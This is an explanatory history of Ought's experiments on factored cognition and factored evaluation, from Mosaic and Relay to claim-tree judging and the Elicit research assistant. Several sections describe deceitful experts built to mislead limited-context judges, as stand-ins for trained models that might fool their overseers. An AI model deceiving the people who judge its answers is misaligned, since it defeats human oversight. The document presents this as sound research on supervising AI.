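# Ought's path from human factored-cognition experiments to the Elicit research assistant

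## What was Ought trying to find out?

Ought is a San Francisco nonprofit that studied how machine learning could help people with questions that have no quick measure of success. Between 2018 and early 2020 it ran experiments in which many people, each seeing only a small part of a problem, tried to solve it together or judge someone else's solution. It then built Elicit, which began as a forecasting tool and became a research assistant in 2021. A user types a question, and language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write their own) help find scientific papers and pull answers from them. Elicit has been a separate company since September 2023.

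### Questions without a score

Developers usually train a machine learning system by scoring its output and adjusting the system until the scores go up. That works well when output is easy to score. A program wins or loses a game of Go, and a video site can count the minutes people spend watching. In a 2019 progress update, Ought contrasted such tasks with questions like which policies would curb climate change or what career a person should pursue, and argued that AI was not on track to help much with these questions. Ought (2020) added everyday examples, including whether to buy a house or pay off student loans, how a company should plan its hiring for the next three to five years, and whether it is really that bad to eat so much bread.

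Such questions are difficult partly because results come late. In a June 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Ought's founder Andreas Stuhlmüller gave the example of choosing which charitable causes to support. An intervention may need ten years or more to show results, and even then people can disagree about whether the results are good. So a donor who wants to reward good advice has to look at the reasoning behind it. But the donor went to an expert because the expert knows more, so the donor cannot check all of the reasoning either.

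Stuhlmüller deliberately made the problem harder by assuming experts who care only about the score the asker gives them. For example, someone with glasses asks whether to get laser eye surgery. One expert says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another says yes, because the surgery pays for itself over ten years. To a person who knows nothing about eye surgery, the two answers look equally good, so a bad answer can earn the same score as a good one. Stuhlmüller saw the same difficulty in paying human specialists and in training machines, and he wanted one arrangement to handle both.

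### The organization and its money

Stuhlmüller was a researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab before he founded Ought. In a summer 2018 update, Ought reported that the US tax authority had approved it as a charity, which let donors deduct their gifts. Jungwon Byun became its first full-time chief operating officer in June 2019, taking charge of finance, recruiting and running the experiments. Byun and Stuhlmüller later co-wrote the main public arguments for Elicit.

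Ought's largest donor was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that funds work on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $525,000, in May 2018, according to its notice of the second, which was for $1,000,000 over two years. Its *Ought — General Support (2020)* records a third grant, of $1,593,333, in January 2020. In late 2018 Ought reported smaller sums: $225,000 over two years from the Future of Life Institute and $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. In February 2020 Ought announced donations of $3.8 million. Open Philanthropy's share of that total equals the sum of its second and third grants. The total also included $900,000 from Paul Christiano, $150,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $100,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

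Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, devised the training method that made Ought's question seem urgent. He also sat on Ought's board and advised Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for its first grant included his excitement about the plan and its own trust in his judgment. It also thought the research was neglected and that Stuhlmüller was ready to change plans that were not working. Because Christiano supplied much of the theory, nearly a quarter of the money announced in 2020, and part of others' reason for giving, outside endorsements of Ought from this period are less independent of one another than a list of donors would suggest.

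### Factored cognition

Ought's central idea, which it called factored cognition, was to answer a hard question by dividing the thinking into small pieces, each done by a person or model with little context. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes by its own clock, but runs so fast that you see its answer at once. That gives you 25 hours of extra work. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, the second layer adds 2,500 hours, and every further layer multiplies the figure by 100. Nobody in this tree of copies thinks for more than 15 minutes or has to understand the whole problem. Ought wanted to know which tasks such a tree could do and which, if any, it couldn't.

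In a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought sketched how to split up the question "Was this a double-blind study?", meaning one in which neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. Ought had models in mind, but people could do the same work. If the paper has thirty paragraphs, thirty people each read one and answer whether it states that there was a placebo. Another person sees only their replies and reports that there was one. Someone else combines this report with the answer to a separate question, whether the patients knew which group they were in, and concludes that the patients were blinded. A second branch of the tree does the same for the researchers. The person at the top sees only the two conclusions and answers yes without having read the paper.

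Each participant's limited view is called a workspace, and the set of subquestions is a decomposition. The example also shows how a decomposition can go wrong. Suppose paragraph 6 describes the placebo as a plain sugar pill, and paragraph 19 mentions that the drug turned patients' urine orange. Anyone who read both would see that the patients could work out which pill they had taken, but two people who each read only one would see nothing odd. The problem would be missed unless somebody thought to ask about visible side effects. Factored cognition therefore depends on whether people can think of the right subquestions without knowing beforehand what the text contains, and in 2018 nobody had much evidence on that.

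### Why so much hung on decomposition

Ought cared about this because of a proposal for training AI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described iterated amplification, a way to train a model on tasks too large for any person to do or even judge. A person, *H*, receives a question and poses subquestions one at a time to copies of the model, *X*. After a fixed number of rounds, *H* writes an answer to the original question, and the developers train *X* to give that answer on its own. To save *H*'s time, a second model learns to imitate *H*'s choices and produces the training examples. At first *X* answers at random, so *H* does all the work and can manage only easy questions. Once *X* has learned to copy those answers, *H* can leave easy subquestions to it and answer slightly harder questions. *X* learns from those answers too,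 and the process repeats. No one needs an outside measure of a good answer, because *H*'s way of splitting questions and combining replies sets the standard.

All of this assumes that a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. If splitting a question never improves the answer, *X* has nothing to learn from the team and training stalls. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it is enough for ten copies together to do 10% better than one, and that the copies can work one after another. They pointed to human organizations, which often do what no individual could, as a reason for optimism. They tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles in which the right decomposition is known. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To find its place after 2*k* shuffles, one asks where it is after *k*, then asks the same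 question again from there. The model learned these puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of decomposition, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. But a hand-written program had taken the place of *H*, and Christiano and colleagues said the experiments shed no light on "whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

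Ought took up that missing part using people, because models could not yet do the work. In 2019 its researchers took GPT-2, then a recent language model from OpenAI, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples of a particular task) to break numerical puzzles into steps. When asked how many cells there are in an adult frog of a certain tiny species, the model was supposed to propose dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. Ought reported that the model matched the human steps 15% of the time. Ought planned to use human participants to test whether decomposition worked, then gradually hand their roles over to models as the models improved.

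Christiano made the case for funding this work in a July 2019 post that called Ought "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment", the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. By then the experiments were mostly about judging answers. A judge who could read only a few hundred characters of a long text used subquestions to choose between answers from an honest expert and a deceitful one. Christiano argued that a trained model behaves, at best, like an expert paid according to its score, so much depends on finding a scoring method that makes experts reveal what they know. Human experts can stand in for models while researchers look for that method. He wanted it to work at scale before models were strong enough to take part, while there was still time to revise or abandon it. He also thought the work would be valuable even if his views on alignment were wrong.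 For example, it is easier to hire someone to run a conference that gets high approval ratings than one that helps participants get what they actually want, and solving that problem would be useful well outside AI.

He disclosed in the same post that he was a donor and a board member. The argument has merit, but it relies heavily on the similarity between a person and a model. A contractor trying to fool a judge for $25 an hour is under far less pressure to find a winning trick than a model that has been through millions of rounds of training. Honest answers might therefore win among people but still lose among models. A loss among people may have been the more useful result, since it would have left little reason to expect better of models.

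### Three commitments and how to test them

Ought's factored-cognition experiments and Elicit share three commitments. These are easy to confuse, and a system can meet one without meeting another, so each needs its own test.

Ought's decomposition of a task succeeds if someone can judge each piece without knowing the rest of the task. Dividing the task into steps does not guarantee this. Anyone can check whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo, but nobody can say whether a worker followed the instruction "Pick out the important parts of this paper" well without knowing what the parts were for.

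Transparency of reasoning is a user's ability to inspect the intermediate steps that actually produced an answer, as opposed to an explanation written afterwards. Iterated amplification would not provide this, although it relies on decomposition. Christiano and colleagues used the human's subquestions only to make training data and then discarded them, and they noted that the finished model might solve the task in a totally different way. They counted this as an advantage because solving a problem as a whole is often far more efficient. By 2022 Ought had taken the opposite approach with Elicit, and described a system whose parts were "not jointly end-to-end optimized", meaning that nobody adjusted them all together to improve one final measure.

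Another question is whether a step is chosen because it is sound or because it raises the final score. For example, the designers of a tool that puts randomized trials ahead of other studies may have reasoned that random assignment guards against certain errors, or they may have noticed that users gave higher ratings when trials came first. The tool looks the same in both cases. The difference appears when ratings favor a step that nobody would defend on its merits, such as leaving out studies that contradict the user.

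Ought later called choosing steps for their soundness "supervising process". The term comes from *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Stuhlmüller and Byun posted in April 2022, so applying it to the work of 2018 to 2020 means reading that work in hindsight. There is some support for this reading. Ought (2022) named factored cognition as the basic problem to solve in building a process-based system, and Stuhlmüller had already said in 2019 that where results are far off one must evaluate "the process and the arguments". But Ought also wrote in 2019 that it would like to use systems trained end-to-end, as long as it could evaluate the quality of their outputs. Its experiments of that period divided up the judging of an expert's answer, but not the expert's own thinking.

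### Outline, 2018 to 2026

- **2018:** Ought builds its first apps for splitting questions, and small groups try them on reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test.
- **March 2019:** The experiments switch from producing answers piece by piece to judging them piece by piece.
- **January 2020:** Ought publishes its last report on the judging experiments.
- **Late 2020:** Ought works on tools for forecasting; in December, as LessWrong's *Ought* records, Byun invites people to test a research assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model.
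- **2021 to 2022:** Elicit becomes a tool for reviewing scientific literature, work that Ought summed up in April 2022.
- **September 2023:** Ought (2023) spins off Elicit as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and expects to do very little itself for some years. Elicit raises $9 million.
- **2025:** Elicit raises $22 million at a valuation of $100 million.
- **August 2026:** Elicit introduces the Elicit Research Agent.

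## Could people solve problems by each doing a small piece?

Ought's first experiments tested factored generation, the use of factored cognition to produce an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives a very small example in which a participant has to list all the nouns in a sentence, and does so by handing parts of the job to other people and combining their answers. In the second half of 2018, Ought ran about 100 participant-hours of experiments (Ought, 2018). Half were on Mosaic, a web app that passes small questions among people who cannot see the whole problem, and half were on Relay, in which people took ten-minute turns at a programming puzzle.

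### How Mosaic divided a question

Typing a question into Mosaic opens a workspace where a participant can write notes, ask subquestions and reply. Suppose the question is how an author's opinion of a painter changes between the first and last paragraphs of a long passage. The participant has 90 seconds, too little time to read the passage carefully, so they ask one subquestion about the author's opinion in the first paragraph and then another about the last.

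Each subquestion opens a new workspace, which Mosaic gives to someone else. That person sees the subquestion and a link to the paragraph, but not the original question or anyone else's work. They can reply directly or split the subquestion further. Their reply goes back to the parent workspace, where a participant combines it with the reply about the other paragraph to answer the original question. The links, which Ought called pointers, let people ask about a long text without copying it into the question.

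Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber built the first version of Mosaic in the spring and summer of 2018. It could display a tree of questions but could not divide the work among several people. By July, Ought had tried it only informally, with one user at a time. Ought planned to have a human manager assign questions to about five participants. The manager's job was harder than expected, so Zak Miller, a web developer, added an automatic scheduler. The scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace, spread the work evenly across the top-level questions, and held each question back until its subquestions had answers.

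A participant could still ignore all this and just read the passage, so Miller added two kinds of limit. The first was a time budget for each workspace, which the participant used up by working or by passing time on to subquestions. Someone with ten minutes might spend one minute planning and give three minutes to each of three subquestions. The second limit capped the number of characters that could enter or leave a workspace.

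After trying time limits, Ought came to prefer character limits. A limit of 90 seconds per workspace forced people to divide the work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the questions harder than necessary. With a limit of 400 characters, or roughly 70 words, participants could take their time with a very small amount of text. This was closer to what Ought wanted to study, since factored cognition does not require people to rush.

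### Seven sessions

In November and December 2018, Ought held seven online sessions in Mosaic, each an hour long and about a week apart. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI) and similar organizations. They spent about 50 hours in total, including time discussing strategy and problems with the app. In six of the seven sessions they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, and in all but the last session they worked under a time limit, usually 90 seconds per workspace. In the second session, for example, the group worked on five SAT questions, each in a separate tree, and compared notes in a chat.

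SAT questions are useful because anyone can look up the right answers. But one person can usually answer them in a few minutes, so a group that divides the work has little room to do better. The sessions could therefore show whether dividing a question makes the answer worse, but not that it makes the answer better, as iterated amplification requires.

The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought attributed this to time, since a question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours with factored cognition. It did not say whether those hours were elapsed time or the total labor of everyone involved. If they were total labor, dividing a question multiplied the work by about twelve. If they were elapsed time, the increase could be much larger, because several people may have been working on the question at once. For example, eight people working for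 an hour would put eight hours of labor into a question that one of them could answer in ten minutes. Ought's remark that the one-hour sessions were too short suggests elapsed time, but a group with five questions open could also run out of time if each took one or two hours of labor.

Neither figure would refute the theory. Iterated amplification uses the group only to train a model, so nobody has to work through the full tree of subquestions each time. The sessions measured roughly how much work it takes to divide a question. It matters much more whether the group's answers are right, and Ought's account of the sessions gives no rate of correct answers.

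The amount of work required was a serious problem for the experiments, because an unfinished tree has no answer to check. Ought therefore added "oracles", participants with unlimited budgets who knew all the background. When a subquestion seemed unlikely to reveal anything about whether decomposition works, an oracle answered it directly, so the others didn't have to work through a whole branch of the tree. In the painter example, an oracle could report what the author says in the first paragraph, and the other participants could spend their time deciding what to ask next.

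Oracles save a lot of time, but they also weaken the test. Someone has to decide in advance which subquestions decomposition could surely handle, which is partly what the experiment was meant to find out. An oracle may also know too much. In the earlier drug trial example, an oracle who has read the whole paper might mention the orange urine when asked about the placebo, and so prevent a mistake that isolated readers would have made.

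Even with oracles, producing answers piece by piece still took a lot of work. *What we do and why* gives no figures for factored generation in early 2019, but Ought wrote there that any interestingly complex task needs "extremely large trees of work". This was one reason Ought switched from producing answers to judging them in March 2019.

The participants also had to learn how to work this way. For instance, they had to decide whether to spend leftover time improving an answer or return it for others to use. They proposed rules in a shared document, but by the end of the year they had not settled on a set that everyone followed. In early trials, Ought had asked participants to hold back, for example by not using all of their time. It later made taking part simpler by letting them do anything the app allowed. Ought also decided that it needed a fairly stable group whose members could get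 better at splitting questions. The seven sessions therefore tested beginners, although Stuhlmüller noted that the participants in Ought's early experiments knew the research behind them, unlike most beginners.

### Ten minutes each

Mosaic is based on the assumption that people should divide a problem into a tree of questions and answers. Ben Goldhaber built the game Relay to see what people would do without that structure. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper with Christiano, came up with the idea. A player opened a shared Google document and a code editor, worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and left. The next player continued from the notes and code already there.

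The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. The site checks answers automatically. One of its simpler problems is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Ought expected a typical problem in the experiment to take one of its players, working alone, 20 to 90 minutes.

Relay restricted people's time much more than their context. Every player could read the original problem and everything earlier players had written, while a participant in Mosaic might not know what the overall question was. In a long game, though, the time limit also restricted context. Some players opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent their whole turn reading it. They could contribute only if an earlier player had set out a piece of work that made sense by itself. On one problem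 about prime numbers, earlier players had noted the need for a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

Between September and November 2018, 98 people signed up. They took 281 turns on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work in total, and solved four. Each problem received only about 70 minutes of work on average, and fifteen had fewer than five turns, which may partly explain the low success rate. One person working without interruption might have needed 70 minutes, and in the relay a new player also had to catch up on the problem every ten minutes.

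Some individual games are more informative than the total. Players of Prize Strings had to count the possible 30-day attendance records of a pupil who is never absent three days in a row and is late no more than once. They built quickly on each other's work and had the right answer after three turns. A Scoop of Blancmange had 13 turns and counts as a failure, although the final answer was wrong only in the eighth decimal place. Seven people worked on Empty Chairs, which needs a lot of mathematics, and made real progress without finishing.

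The longest game was Pandigital Step Numbers, which took 41 turns, or nearly seven hours. The problem asks how many numbers of up to 40 digits contain every digit from 0 to 9 and have neighboring digits that always differ by exactly one. The players wrote a program that tracked which digits each number had used so far. One line failed to mark the first digit as used, and the mistake was still there when the last player stopped. It is difficult to find one wrong line in ten minutes in a long program that other people wrote. Testing the program on ten-digit numbers would probably have exposed the mistake, because only one, 9876543210, fits the description.

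Ought found that writing such checks helped. It also helped when players spent part of their turn preparing for the next one, for example by restating the problem in simpler words or tidying the notes. Some kept a list of tasks and marked which were ready to do and which still needed to be made more concrete. Others put labels in square brackets or crossed out old ideas so that the next person could quickly see what to skip. Goldhaber came to think that whoever hands over a piece of work should first decide exactly what they need back. Most of this is familiar from ordinary teamwork, and Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies were best.

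The Relay experiment also couldn't show how much dividing the work contributed to the failures. The players varied so much in skill that some could not have solved these problems alone with unlimited time, so a group's failure may have had nothing to do with the ten-minute turns. The players were also mostly strangers who couldn't know whether to trust the code they inherited, and some of it did contain errors. They usually needed several turns to learn to leave the next person in a better position instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves. But they averaged fewer than three turns each, and most had even fewer because a small number of players did much of the work.

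Ought did not rigorously compare Relay with people solving the same problems alone. Relay was probably slower, at least for inexperienced players. Ought tried fixed teams to address these difficulties, and later set the project aside.

### Letting a computer repeat the steps

People did every step in Mosaic and Relay by hand. Many steps in a large tree are the same, so Ought also built two prototypes that recorded what a person did and repeated it when the same situation came up again. In July 2018 Ought still planned to put off extensive experiments until it had a web app with this ability, and wondered whether it had built Mosaic too soon. By December it had gone ahead without such an app, to get some evidence while the prototypes matured.

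Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote Ought's *Patchwork*, which runs in a text window and shows the user one workspace at a time. The user has four commands: "ask" poses a subquestion, "scratch" changes the notes, "unlock" opens a link, and "reply" gives an answer. Users can pass links on without opening them, so they can include the answer to one question in a second question before seeing it. They have to wait only when they want to read the result.

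These unopened links make the recording useful. For example, a user might ask whether a list of names is in alphabetical order. The question contains only a link to the list, so the user unlocks it and finds the first name and a link to the rest. The user then asks whether the rest is in order. This question looks identical to the first because the names are again hidden behind a link, so Patchwork reuses the recorded step and unlocks the link without asking anyone. A few recorded steps can therefore handle lists of any length.

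For this to work, the program had to assume that people always respond to the same screen in the same way. That assumption is harmless for putting names in order but doubtful for deciding whether an author is being sarcastic, a task in which the exact same screen would seldom come up twice anyway. Time budgets made matches rarer still, since a workspace with 90 seconds left differs from one with 80, so Ought suggested showing budgets only to the nearest power of ten. The program also had no good way to handle a subquestion that nobody could answer, so a user might be asked to multiply seven by "I can't answer that question".

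Derek Elkins, a research engineer who joined Ought in November 2018, wrote a successor called Affable, which can export the recorded steps as a readable computer program. Elkins tested it on the lambda calculus, a notation from mathematical logic that can express any calculation a computer can carry out. He evaluated two short expressions by answering Affable's questions. The first, (λx.x)(λy.y), takes a function that returns its input and applies it to another function of the same kind. The second, (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), uses a function that takes two inputs and returns the first. After that, Affable could evaluate every other expression without human help, including ones that raise numbers to a power and ones that run forever. Elkins confirmed this by reading the exported program.

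Two examples were enough because the lambda calculus has few rules. It has only three kinds of expression, and Elkins followed a known procedure for evaluating them. Once he had been through every step, a longer expression only required repeating the same steps.

The result shows that working only in small workspaces does not in itself limit what people can compute, and that a finite amount of human work can set off a calculation of any length. But Elkins already knew which steps to take, and the steps were also known for the five puzzles on which Christiano and colleagues trained their model. Nobody has a list of steps for working out what an author thinks of a painter, so the participants in Mosaic had to invent them as they went along. If factored cognition fails on such a question, it is probably because people cannot find the right steps, even though the system could carry them out.

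### Ought's verdict

At the end of 2018, Ought was reluctant to draw conclusions about whether factored cognition works. Its tentative view was that the approach "seems neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It felt confident that its participants could learn to answer SAT reading questions reliably with somewhat more practice and more time per question, though the groups had solved only a few so far. Ought also thought that these questions probably did not test the hardest part of the problem.

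Ought described all of the experiments as exploratory. They were meant to improve the apps, the strategies and the choice of questions, not to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. After the switch to judging answers, Stuhlmüller also wrote that the purpose so far had been to get good feedback on the setup, "not to gather object-level data", and that the experiments had changed a lot from week to week. He thought it would have been a mistake to stop refining them at any point and run a larger version. Because the experiments kept changing, Ought never ran one fixed version of factored generation often enough to measure how well it worked.

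## Could people with little context tell good expert answers from bad ones?

In March 2019, Ought turned to factored evaluation, in which participants judge other people's answers piece by piece. Instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant now saw two possible answers and chose the better one. Participants who could not tell which was better could split the question into smaller ones. By October, more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week on the new experiments, about three times the total hours for the seven Mosaic sessions.

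### Four reasons for the switch

Ought argued that if experts can already answer a question well, nobody needs to reproduce their ability by combining many small pieces of work. A patient who wants an opinion on a scan can ask a radiologist instead of a hundred people who each look at one small part of it. But the patient still has to tell whether the radiologist's opinion is good.

Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. Ought's example was Sudoku. Filling in the grid may take half an hour, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute by looking for repeated digits. Sudoku is a favorable example because its rules define exactly what counts as a solution, whereas no such rules exist for career advice.

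Ought's experience with factored generation also pointed toward factored evaluation. Oracles, knowledgeable people who supplied answers, could already answer for whole branches of a tree. Ought could therefore explore only the branches most likely to fail, and let an adversary who looked for mistakes choose them. This setup was already close to factored evaluation.

The last reason for the switch was that a judge who compares two flawed answers can show developers which one to reward in training. Suppose a person shows a model that the nouns in "The dog chased the cat over the fence" are dog, cat and fence. One version of the model leaves out "fence" and another adds "chased". The person's list shows that both answers are wrong but not which is worse, so developers can't use it to reward the better one. Stuhlmüller likened the switch to moving from imitation learning, in which a model copies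 examples, to reinforcement learning, in which it tries to earn a higher score.

Ought preferred to use existing experts, including machines and even systems trained end-to-end, as long as people could evaluate the answers. An expert could reach an answer by any method, including a neural network that nobody can follow, and only the judging had to happen in small steps. The expert's replies to a judge would not necessarily reveal that method. Ought did not argue against end-to-end training until 2022.

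### One judge, two experts

Ought first set up factored evaluation as a game. The judge had to answer a question about a text, such as what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters (roughly 110 words), much less than a full review. Two experts could read the whole text, and each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to get a wrong answer accepted.

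Before choosing, the judge could ask up to six questions. Each question started a new round, in which the experts gave competing answers and a different judge, who could ask questions in the same way, had to pick one. A branch ended when a judge chose an answer without asking anything. The deceitful expert could mislead the judge in many ways, but neither expert could misquote the text or lie about where a quotation came from.

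In his June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller gave an example based on a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. The judge had to decide whether the plan could have worked. One answer was that it had fundamental problems, and the other was that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both sound plausible to someone who has never heard of the project.

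The judge asked for the best argument for one answer over the other, and was told that the television show *MythBusters* had proved that one can build a boat from this material. The next question was how strong that argument was. One expert called it strong, and the other said that some claims refuted it, including that the show's presenters doubted the idea would work at full size. Another judge then had to decide whether they had really doubted it. One expert quoted a passage about the material being bulletproof, and the other quoted one saying that the presenters had built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. This choice was easy, and it settled the question above it, which helped to settle the one above that.

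Honesty should be the better strategy in such a game if the judges at the bottom choose correctly. The deceitful expert then gains nothing by lying about a detail that a short quotation can settle. Judges one level up can rely on the answers they receive, so lies fail there too, and so on up to the original question. But a mistake at the bottom can also carry upward. If the last judge had picked the quotation about bulletproof material, every judge above would have been working from a false answer.

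Isolated judges may also miss a contradiction between two answers that look fine separately. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, gave an example in its description of similar contests that Beth Barnes and colleagues held between human debaters. Suppose a deceitful player claims there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four. The player argues that there are three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). Each statement is acceptable on its own, but together they count 5 twice. Barnes and colleagues let debaters question each other and quote the replies, so a player had to stick to one meaning of "between". In Ought's game, a judge would have had to think to ask whether both ranges included 5.

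The experts' incentives were also unequal. Ought told the honest expert to be as accurate and helpful as possible. It told the other expert to write a plausible answer that would be clearly wrong to anyone who had read the whole article, and rewarded this expert for fooling the judge. The honest expert was not rewarded for winning at that stage, so a loss might have come from a lack of effort rather than a weakness in the method.

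### Two months without an answer

The method could succeed only if judges consistently chose the honest answer, even against a very skilled deceiver. In October 2019, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that judges could do this.

One difficulty was deciding what to ask. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as participants played, got feedback and tried to win. Participants invented clever tactics, but many relied on the particular rules or on the way Pitchfork reviews are written. Ought wanted strategies that would also help someone judge advice on a medical procedure. It concluded that a few people with a background in probability and logic would have to work on the problem full time.

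By then Ought had collected several quite different strategies. Erol Can Akbaba, a participant, proposed splitting each answer into separate claims and having the experts give evidence for each. Liam Donovan suggested asking the experts for the probability that each answer was the better one, and which parts of it were likely to mislead. Christiano and William Saunders, a research intern at Ought, had the judge always ask which procedure to use for comparing the answers, and then follow it. Saunders and Mati Roy, who helped run the experiments, each worked on having experts set out a complete argument in advance for a judge to check. Ought thought none of these strategies was sufficient on its own.

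The trees of questions also grew out of control, just as they had in factored generation. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions, and after more than two months the first judge still had no answer. If every judge asks all six questions, there are 6 subquestions at the first level, 36 at the second and 216 at the third, for a total of 258, each requiring two experts and a judge.

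Ought's remedy was a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agreed to explore only one path down the tree and to accept each other's answers everywhere else. In a tree with three levels, that left three disputes to settle instead of 258. But the experts had to choose the path well, because if the deceitful answer depended on a false statement in another branch, the honest expert would already have agreed to accept that statement.

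### Several judges for one question

Even good participants sometimes misread a question or clicked the wrong answer, and a single mistake could let the deceitful expert win the game. Ought therefore began to look into ensembling, which means giving the same task to several people and combining their answers, for instance by a vote.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. After reading a debate between two AI systems, individual judges were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before it. A weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges who heard from only one AI expert, which argued for an assigned answer, did not improve. These results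 are some evidence that opposing experts and combined judgments help human judges. But the judges read entire debates, so the experiments did not test whether people can judge an answer when each sees only a fragment.

### Arguments laid out as trees

After the difficulties with the game, Ought decided to develop strategies itself and test them in smaller stages. It also recruited ten academics to review its experiments. In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by Saunders and five colleagues. In this study, experts wrote out an entire argument beforehand, so the judges no longer had to think of questions, and each judge checked one step of the argument.

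An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident about whether the claim was true. Even if they thought it was false, they then built a case for it as a claim tree, in which subclaims supported the main claim and quotations supported the subclaims. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

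Ought tested three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim, so their answers showed how well people could guess. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the argument also had subclaims, and Ought divided its steps among different judges. Some judges checked a single subclaim against its quotations. Others saw the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. In the usual form of debate, a judge reads everything before naming a winner.

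One of the trees, which Ought simplified for its report, was about a film that China had banned. The expert claimed that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached the rest of the world despite the ban. Four subclaims supported this:

- The reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism.
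- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

This argument has five steps, since judges have to check each of the four subclaims and then decide whether they establish the main claim. The last step is flawed. The reviewer was glad that the film was spreading, but for its artistic treatment of history rather than its politics. None of the subclaims mentions what the reviewer was glad about, so the judges filled the gap themselves and accepted the false claim. The opposing expert couldn't warn them, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation from the review, and a film review doesn't contain sentences about what is missing from someone else's argument.

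### One weak step

At least four people estimated the probability that each step was valid. Ought then took a set percentile of their estimates and passed the step if that figure met a threshold. The 50th percentile is the middle estimate, and a very low percentile is close to the most doubtful judge's estimate.

Suppose four judges put the probability at 20%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The 25th percentile is 57.5%, so the step passes a threshold of 50%. The 1st percentile is 21.5%, so the same step fails a threshold of 23%.

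Ought classified the main claim as true only if every step passed, because it was more worried about accepting false claims than about rejecting true ones. The rule does make false claims less likely to be accepted. Suppose an argument has one bad step, which judges wrongly accept 30% of the time, and three sound steps, which they accept 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the argument passes only 22% of the time.

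But the rule also rejects many true claims. If an argument has four sound steps and judges accept each one 90% of the time, all four pass only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With eight steps, the figure is 43%. Ought hoped that a depth-5 tree would one day settle more claims reliably than a depth-2 tree. If every claim in such a tree had three subclaims, there would be 121 steps, and judges would have to accept each sound step about 99.7% of the time for 66% of true claims to pass. Judges sometimes misread film reviews, so they are unlikely to be that accurate. A larger tree would need much easier steps or a less strict rule.

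### What the judges got right

Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 51 trees. It analyzed the 49 trees in which every step had at least four judgments. The main claim was true in 24 of these trees and false in 25. The depth-2 versions contained 207 steps.

Participants who saw only the main claim could not tell whether it was true. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 correctly. So any success at greater depths came from the arguments and quotations, not from what people already knew about films.

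For each depth, Ought then looked for the settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, above 80%. Recall is the share of true claims that the judges accept, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The last two rows of the table show results for depth 2 with other settings.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
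|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the best settings for depth 2, the judges accepted 11 claims, ten of which were true, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Overall they were right about 34 of the 49 trees, compared with 25 for someone who rejected every claim.

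These figures look better than they should because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. For example, the depth-0 judges had no evidence, yet Ought still found settings that gave them perfect precision, under which they accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. With a different percentile and threshold, precision at depth 2 fell from 0.91 to 0.60, so four in ten accepted claims were false. Some nearby settings did almost as well, such as a threshold of 29% with the 1st percentile, which gave a precision of 0.90, but Ought found that good settings were rare.

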